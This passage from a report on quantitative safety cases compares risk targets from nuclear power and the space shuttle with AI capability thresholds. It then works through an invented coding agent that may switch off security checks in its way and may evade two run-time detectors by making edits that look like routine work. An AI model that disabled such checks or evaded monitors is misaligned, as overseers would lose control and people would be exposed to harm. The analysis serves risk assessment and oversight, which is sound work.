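AI developers may be especially prone to this problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that research on safety cases for advanced AI concentrates on justifying a finished system at deployment. In older industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and let it influence design choices. A safety case that starts later can become what safety engineers call "paper safety", a document that only formalizes a decision already made. A developer that has already built and announced a model has a strong reason to find that its risk is below the limit.

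Developers can make it harder for themselves to adjust a calculation until it meets the target by fixing the method before they see any results and by letting outsiders supply some of the inputs. The experts at Sizewell B are an encouraging example, because they all knew the answer was supposed to be 0.0001 and still wouldn't agree to it.

### Hazards missing from the calculation

A system can appear to meet its target because the analysts left something out. HSE worried about operators who misunderstand the state of a plant and disable several safety systems at once. At Three Mile Island, operators shut off the emergency cooling after misreading their instruments. HSE admitted that such mistakes were too rare to predict how often they would happen at a particular plant.

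In 1988, HSE put the calculated chance of an uncontrolled release of radioactivity at about 1 in 1 million per year, but added a margin by treating the real chance as anything up to 1 in 100,000. By 1992, it had concluded that good design could keep the effect of human factors on large releases below a factor of ten.

The tenfold margin was a judgement, though not an absurd one, since core damage has occurred about two to five times as often as the industry's cautious calculations implied. It would be too small for the coding agent, because a 5% chance that the agent's safety argument is flawed raised its risk from 1 to 51 per million tasks, and a tenfold margin would allow for only 10. Borrowing a margin from an industry with thousands of reactor-years of experience is not cautious for a system that is a few months old.

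### False precision and the space shuttle

*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns that numerical scores can also hide uncertainty and give a false sense of precision. The standard example is again Challenger. Feynman reported to the commission that NASA's managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000 per flight, while working engineers gave figures closer to 1 in 100.

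Challenger was lost on the shuttle programme's 25th mission. The managers' risk estimate implied a 1 in 4,000 chance of losing a shuttle by then, while the engineers' estimate implied a 22% chance. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, or about one in 68.

The criticism is partly right, because the managers' figure gave them unjustified comfort. But if both groups had used words, they might all have called a disaster "unlikely" and never noticed that their estimates differed by a factor of 1,000. The numbers made the disagreement visible, but nobody made the two groups resolve it. The record of earlier rocket flights could have helped, since about one in 25 had failed, and anyone claiming a risk thousands of times lower should have had to explain why.

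Assessors can also avoid false precision by giving less precise numbers. Murray and colleagues describe a proposal by Wisakanto and others to sort AI risks into bands that each span an order of magnitude. Even a band such as "between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100" would have shown that NASA's managers and engineers could not both be right.

### Whether targets have changed decisions

In a few cases, numbers clearly affected what people built. The specification for the Thames Barrier required the yearly chance of a freak tide overtopping it to be below 1 in 1,000. HSE studied the industrial installations at Canvey Island, on the Thames, where an accident could have affected many people living nearby. The study led to improvements, after which HSE calculated the chance of an accident with more than 1,500 casualties at about 1 in 5,000 per year.

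At Canvey Island, the risk calculation seems to have mattered more than any target. HSE later used the figures from the Canvey and Thames Barrier decisions to work out what risk society would tolerate, so those decisions helped to produce a target. HSE also adopted the benchmark for new nuclear stations partly because the stations could broadly meet it. A target chosen in that way may stop standards from slipping, but it is unlikely to make designers do much more than they already do.

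Britain's recent experience also casts doubt on whether a numeric target gets people to stop reducing risk. *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) blamed disproportionate costs partly on a lack of clear direction about tolerable risk, as Nuclear Engineering International reports, and recommended that risks at or below the broadly acceptable level should normally count as ALARP. Yet HSE had published almost the same stopping point in 1992. Engineers and inspectors apparently kept pursuing reductions below it, perhaps because regulators rarely get into trouble for asking for more.

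The review wanted the government to define tolerable risk rather than leave this to individual regulators. Keir Starmer, as prime minister, accepted all 47 of its recommendations (British Safety Council, *A new path for nuclear*). By September 2026, only 10 had made significant progress, and some clarifications of risk definitions were more than 90 days late (Wangmo, *Government 'slow walking' on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, 2026). The Office for Nuclear Regulation is also revising its Safety Assessment Principles and expected to publish the final version in December 2026 (nuclear-news, *Nuclear industry and public invited to shape new regulatory principles for future*, 2026).

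None of these cases compares similar projects with and without a target, so they are weak evidence that targets improve decisions on average. They do show that numbers can shape a design and start a useful argument, as at Sizewell B.

### Thresholds for AI

AI developers mostly set limits on what a model can do rather than on how much harm it may cause. Ziosi and colleagues, who surveyed the field in April 2026, call these limits capability thresholds. Some developers halt development or withhold the model when it crosses a threshold. Others, including Anthropic and OpenAI, require stricter safeguards at each successive threshold. A threshold may be defined by a test score, but the score isn't a probability of harm. Models with the same score could pose very different risks, depending on who has access to them and how many attackers want to use them.

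Ziosi and colleagues also found that developers often leave out a safety margin. They say the European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice requires one, to allow for abilities that improve after the assessment, evaluations that don't reveal everything a model can do, and safeguards that people evade or switch off. This margin resembles HSE's allowance for hazards it couldn't calculate. Developers must also explain why they are deploying a model. But the code lets them express a risk in words, such as "moderate", or in numbers, such as a range of probabilities and a range of damage in euros. A developer can therefore comply without setting a numerical limit on harm.

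Many developers instead ask whether a new model adds risk compared with a baseline, such as their previous model or a competitor's. This way, they don't have to say how much total risk is acceptable. But if each release is allowed to be 10% riskier than the one before, the tenth could be about 2.6 times as risky as the starting point, even though every release passed. Ziosi and colleagues warn that shifting baselines like these could let risk grow unnoticed across the industry.

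Murray and colleagues want limits on the harm itself. A regulator could then compare their estimates of yearly damage from AI-assisted cyberattacks with a legal maximum. Cybercrime suits this method because people already count its costs in money. Loss of control over an AI system has no comparable record of past losses, and discrimination is hard to quantify.

Even with good estimates, someone would have to decide whether a risk limit covers each system or all of them together. HSE suggested in 1988 that one considerable accident in 10,000 years, from a whole programme of reactors, would be just tolerable. It dropped the programme limit in 1992 because it didn't know what future reactors would be like and the government would approve them one at a time, but it kept a limit for each plant. AI companies also release models one at a time, so a limit for each model would leave the total risk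 uncontrolled.

### A score of 0.18 against a limit of 0.25

Lee and colleagues give an example of a safety argument that uses a threshold. An organisation has set a risk limit of 0.25 for an AI system that analyses processes. Testing and field data give the system a risk score of 0.18, which is below the limit, so the system counts as acceptable for deployment.

The example gives no definition of the score, which could be a probability of harm, a share of failed tests or a weighted mixture of several things. It also gives no reason for choosing 0.25 as the limit, no safety margin, and no indication of how uncertain the 0.18 is. If the score is the share of tests that the system failed, then 9 failures in 50 tests and 90 failures in 500 tests both give 0.18. But the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 29% in the first case, which is over the limit, and about 21% in the second, which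 is under it.

Lee and colleagues meant only to illustrate a type of reasoning, and their template for threshold arguments is much more demanding. Under it, developers define their measures, justify the limits, state in advance how they will combine results, and carry the uncertainty through to the conclusion.

Their longer case study comes closer to this but uses its limit in two different ways. In the study, an AI system replaces one of two human reviewers in a government process for scoring tenders. On 200 synthetic tenders, pairs of human reviewers were inconsistent 3.0% of the time, and human-AI pairs 2.8%. The claim is that the new process is no worse than the old one, and the limit is 5%. Lee and colleagues compare that limit with the 2.8% in one place, but elsewhere they describe it as a limit on the difference between the two processes. The first reading would allow the AI process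 to be inconsistent up to 5% of the time and the second up to 8%, so a process noticeably worse than the human one could pass under either.

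## One safety argument calculated by each method

Suppose the coding agent's developer requires only that the expected rate of serious harm, averaged over everything the developer is unsure about, not exceed one per million tasks. The agent has passed an evaluation, and two detectors monitor its work. All numbers in this example are invented.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance, before the evaluation, that the agent has a dangerous tendency | 5% |
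| Evaluation's miss rate (it passes an agent with the tendency) | 20% |
| Evaluation's false alarm rate (it fails an agent without the tendency) | 10% |
| Dangerous actions per task, with the tendency | 0.001 |
| Dangerous actions per task, without the tendency | 0.000001 |
| OOD detector's miss rate | 20% |
| Monitor's miss rate | 5% |

The tendency might be to switch off security checks that get in the agent's way. The last two miss rates are the shares of dangerous actions missed. An alarm from either detector stops the action, and every dangerous action that both miss causes one serious harm.

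Real developers gather similar evidence. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes evaluations, monitoring during training and deployment, and adversarial audits.

### Multiplying the rates

Imagine 1,000 agents like this one. Fifty have the tendency, and 10 of those pass the evaluation. Of the 950 without it, 855 pass. So 10 of the 865 agents that pass have the tendency, or 1.16%. The expected number of dangerous actions per task is then

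0.01156 × 0.001 + 0.98844 × 0.000001 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁵

Agents with the tendency are rare after the evaluation, but they account for 92% of this figure. If the detectors miss actions independently, both miss 20% × 5%, or 1%, of them:

1.25 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.01 = 1.25 × 10⁻⁷

That is 0.125 serious harms per million tasks, an eighth of the limit.

This calculation is a small event tree, which starts from an initiating event and follows the success or failure of each safety system in turn. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) traces the first large-scale use of event trees to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 1975 Reactor Safety Study.

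The rate of 0.125 per million is a weighted average of two possible rates. An agent without the tendency would cause harm 0.01 times per million tasks, and an agent with it would cause harm 10 times. The developer therefore has a 1.16% chance of releasing an agent that causes harm at ten times the limit, even though the average is well within it.

### When both detectors miss the same actions

An agent with the tendency may do its damage through edits that look like routine work, which neither detector is likely to flag. A Bayesian network can represent this with an arrow from the tendency to the joint miss rate. Suppose both detectors miss 5% of the dangerous actions of an agent with the tendency, and still 1% of the others:

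0.01156 × 0.001 × 0.05 + 0.98844 × 0.000001 × 0.01 = 5.9 × 10⁻⁷

The expected harm is nearly five times higher than before, but still within the limit. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) gives clear assumptions as one reason for using such networks. A reviewer can see that the result depends on the 5% and ask where the developer got it, though the developer may have no good answer.

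A worst-case calculation doesn't need that number. It sets the joint miss rate for every agent to that of the better detector, 5%:

1.25 × 10⁻⁵ × 0.05 = 6.3 × 10⁻⁷

This is only slightly higher than the network's result because the network already included the worst-case assumption for agents with the tendency, and those agents take most of the dangerous actions.

The worst case covers any overlap between the detectors, but it still relies on the monitor's assumed 5% miss rate. If an agent with the tendency is better at getting past the monitor, the joint miss rate could exceed 5%. In the network, expected harm reaches the limit when both detectors miss 8.6% of that agent's dangerous actions, 1.7 times the assumed rate. The car monitor's miss rate in the driving experiment rose by a slightly larger factor.

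### One per cent doubt about the argument

Every calculation so far meets the target, but only if the argument behind it is sound. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, for instance because some actions bypass both detectors, and that the agent would then do serious harm in one task in 1,000. With independent detectors, the total is

0.99 × 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.01 × 0.001 = 1.0 × 10⁻⁵

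This is ten harms per million tasks, ten times the limit. Assuming the worst about the overlap between the detectors would raise the total only from 10.1 to 10.6. If the agent causes a serious harm, there is a 99% chance that the argument was wrong and a 1% chance that the detectors missed an action in the way the developer had calculated.

To meet the target with independent detectors, the chance *q* that the argument is wrong must satisfy

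(1 − *q*) × 1.25 × 10⁻⁷ + *q* × 0.001 ≤ 10⁻⁶

so *q* must be below about 0.09%, or roughly 1 in 1,100. With the worst-case overlap, it must be below about 0.04%. Few developers could defend either figure for a single argument. A second, independent argument of the kind Ord and colleagues recommend could have nearly a 9% chance of being wrong and still bring the 1% down far enough.

A developer who reports confidence instead of expected harm would get a more reassuring result from the same inputs. The agent meets the limit if it lacks the tendency (1.16% doubt) and the argument is sound (1% doubt). Under the sum-of-doubts rule, confidence that the agent meets the limit is at least 97.8%. A regulator who requires 95% confidence in the limit would approve the agent, while one who requires expected harm below the limit would reject it on the same evidence. The first regulator ignores how much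 harm the agent does in the remaining 2% of cases.

### The conservative bound

Conservative Bayesian inference starts from confidence in a rate, and these inputs supply one. An agent without the tendency does harm at most 0.05 times per million tasks, even if the detectors overlap completely. Leaving aside doubt about the argument itself, the assessor can therefore be 98.84% confident that the rate is below 10⁻⁷. Suppose the assessor rounds this to 99% and states nothing else. Before the agent has done any work, the bound on the chance of harm in the next task is

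0.01 + 10⁻⁷ − 0.01 × 10⁻⁷ ≈ 0.01

This bound is about 80,000 times the product of the rates. The assessor discarded the estimate that an agent with the tendency does harm in 10 to 50 of every million tasks, so the bound allows for that agent doing harm in every task. Keeping an upper limit of one harm in 1,000 tasks for the doubtful cases would reduce the bound to 1.0 × 10⁻⁵, the same as the result with 1% doubt about the argument.

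After a million harm-free tasks, the claim falls to about 1.04 × 10⁻⁷, just above the stated rate of 10⁻⁷. The worst case is now an agent that does harm about 1.1 times per million tasks, which had a one in three chance of completing the million tasks without harm. As Salako and Muhammad explain, whether a set of prior beliefs is conservative depends on the observations and on the claim. An assessor therefore has to recalculate the worst case as the record grows.

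The claim would meet the target much earlier, after about 4,100 harm-free tasks, again mostly because the assessor began with 99% confidence.

Bishop and colleagues assume perfect checking, which is especially hard to achieve here because the harms are the dangerous actions that both detectors miss. Someone has to look for those actions by other means. OpenAI, for example, audits its current internal traffic in addition to testing its monitors on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

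Even if the audits find each harm with a probability of only one half, a million tasks without a known harm give a claim of 1.07 × 10⁻⁷, almost as low as with perfect checking. But if nobody would ever notice the harms in the 1% of cases that the assessor doubts, the million tasks raise the claim slightly, from 0.010 to 0.011, for the same reason as with a blind check.

Ammann, Brilliant and Knight (1992), in *The Effect of Imperfect Error Detection on Reliability Assessment*, found a similar limit in software testing. Testers who overlook some failures may still be able to show that a failure rate is very low. But they can't necessarily raise their confidence as high as they want without making very strong assumptions about how well they detect failures. Ammann and colleagues thought these assumptions were unlikely to hold in practice.

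### Judging the argument without a total

Reviewers who decline to give an overall figure can still sort the concerns by size, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend. Overlap between the detectors could add at most 0.5 harms per million tasks, which is half the limit, so it is a minor concern that reviewers should track alongside others. Doubt about the argument could add 10, a significant concern that the developer has to deal with before reviewers can accept the argument.

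The reviewers can reach this verdict without settling on 1%. If a wrong argument would mean harm in one task in 1,000, any doubt above 0.1% is enough by itself to exceed the limit. They may find it much easier to agree that the doubt is above 0.1% than on its exact size.

### The results together

| Method | Serious harms per million tasks | Meets the limit of 1? |
|---|---|---|
| Multiply rates, independent detectors | 0.125 | Yes |
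| Bayesian network, joint miss rate of 5% with the tendency | 0.59 | Yes |
| Worst-case overlap between detectors | 0.63 | Yes |
| Independent detectors, 1% doubt about the argument | 10.1 | No |
| Sum of doubts | No expected rate | At least 97.8% confidence that it does |
| Conservative bound, before operation | 10,000 | No |
| Conservative bound, a million harm-free tasks, perfect checking | 0.104 | Yes |
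| Conservative bound, a million tasks, doubtful harms never noticed | About 11,000 | No |
| Sorting the concerns | No total | Not until the developer resolves the doubt about the argument |

In the rows for the conservative bound, "no" means only that the assessor's stated beliefs don't guarantee the target.

In this example, the choice of method affects the result more than any plausible error in the detectors' miss rates, so a developer who wanted a favourable answer could pick a method that gives one. The European Union's Code of Practice calls for "state of the art" risk modelling, but Jackson and colleagues say that it doesn't define the term and that experts haven't agreed on what it means. A regulator could limit developers' freedom to choose by requiring them to include doubt about the argument when they report expected harm, and to say who would notice a harm that the detectors missed.

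### Which input matters most

Because the inputs are imaginary, the totals are less useful than seeing how they change with each input. The next table shows expected harms per million tasks after a tenfold improvement in one input at a time, assuming the detectors are independent.

| Input reduced tenfold | No doubt about the argument | 1% doubt about the argument |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 10.12 |
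| Prior chance of the tendency | 0.021 | 10.02 |
| Evaluation's miss rate | 0.022 | 10.02 |
| Evaluation's false alarm rate | 0.115 | 10.11 |
| Dangerous actions with the tendency | 0.021 | 10.02 |
| Dangerous actions without the tendency | 0.117 | 10.12 |
| Either run-time detector's miss rate | 0.013 | 10.01 |
| Chance that the argument is wrong | – | 1.13 |
| Rate of harm if the argument is wrong | – | 1.12 |

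If the argument is certain to be sound, a better run-time detector helps most, because its miss rate multiplies everything else. Improving the evaluation tenfold helps less, since some of the harm comes from agents without the tendency. The evaluation's false alarms hardly affect safety, but the developer loses 95 of the 950 harmless agents because of them.

Setting the prior too low matters more than setting it too high. Raising it tenfold, from 5% to 50%, increases the expected harm almost fifteenfold, to 1.8 per million tasks, and the agent then fails even if there is no doubt about the argument. The harm grows more than tenfold because a pass multiplies the odds of the tendency, and the prior odds rise nineteenfold, from 1:19 to 1:1.

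With 1% doubt about the argument, the two inputs that describe that doubt affect the expected harm far more than the others do. Reducing either one tenfold removes nearly 90% of the expected harm, but the agent still narrowly fails. Reducing both tenfold would lower the total to about 0.2 per million.

If run-time detectors don't help when the argument is wrong, even two perfect ones would leave 10 harms per million tasks. Better detectors can change the verdict only when the doubt is below 0.1%. At 0.05%, for example, the agent passes with independent detectors, at about 0.6 harms per million tasks, but fails with the worst-case overlap, at about 1.1. The independent detectors' calculated misses account for more of the expected harm than a mistake in the argument does only when the doubt is below about 1 in 8,000.
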